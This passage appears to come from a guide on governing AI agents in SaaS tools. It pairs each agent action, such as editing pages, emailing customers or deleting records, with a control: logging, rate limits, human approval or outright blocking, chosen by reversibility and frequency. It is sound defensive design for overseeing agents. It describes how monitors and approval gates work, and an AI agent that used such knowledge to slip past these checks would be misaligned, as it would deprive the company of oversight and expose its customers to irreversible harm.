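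*Auditable Agents* gives a more general reason to combine the methods, concluding that no check before, during or after an agent runs is enough alone. Before an agent starts, a company can inspect its code and settings but can't yet see what it will do. While the agent runs, a program can block actions and create records, but only where that program has access. Afterward, an investigator can combine evidence from many systems but can't recreate evidence that nobody captured. Blocking prevents harm, and records let a company determine whether an agent followed the rules and who was responsible.

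### Choosing a control for each action

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a process in which a company first blocks actions that are never acceptable, then allows low-risk ones automatically, and sends the rest to a person. The company sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do. For agents on a SaaS platform, the speed and frequency of actions also matter, because they determine whether an alert can arrive in time and whether a person can review every request.

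| Action | Reversible? | Speed | Sensitivity | Frequency | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a project page | Yes, from the page history | One at a time | Low | Constant | Allow and log |
| Update customer records | Yes, if the old values survive | Hundreds a minute | Medium | Daily | Rate limit, backup and automatic suspension |
| Read invoices | A leak is not | Hundreds a minute | High | Constant | Narrow scope, rate limit and a log of reads |
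| Email an existing customer | No | One at a time | Medium | Constant | Automatic check of recipient and attachments, with a daily cap |
| Email a new outside address | No | One at a time | High | A few a day | Approval that shows the full message |
| Export the whole customer list | No | Seconds | High | Rare | Block for agents; an employee does it |
| Delete records permanently | No | Seconds | High | Rare | Remove the scope; an employee does it |

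A company should usually consider first whether an action can be undone. If someone can undo it easily, a log and a backup are often sufficient, even if the agent performs it frequently. If nobody can undo it and the agent rarely needs it, blocking it causes little disruption. The hardest actions to control are both irreversible and frequent, such as replies to customers. A person can't read thousands of them carefully, so the company has to rely on an automatic check, limit how many the agent can send and accept that some mistakes will get through.

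A company can start by using a month of its own logs to count how often each agent performs each type of action. It can then check whether anyone has ever successfully undone that type of action, and assign a control. If one reviewer would get more than about 20 approval requests a day, the approval category is probably too broad. For example, requiring approval only for emails to new recipients, rather than for all emails, may remove most of the requests.

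Actions classed as reversible need a test as well. Notion's 30-day trash helps only if someone notices in time that a page is missing. If employees open some pages only once a quarter, the company should treat an agent's deletion of those pages as effectively permanent. An administrator can test this by having an agent delete a test page and timing how long it takes anyone to ask about it.
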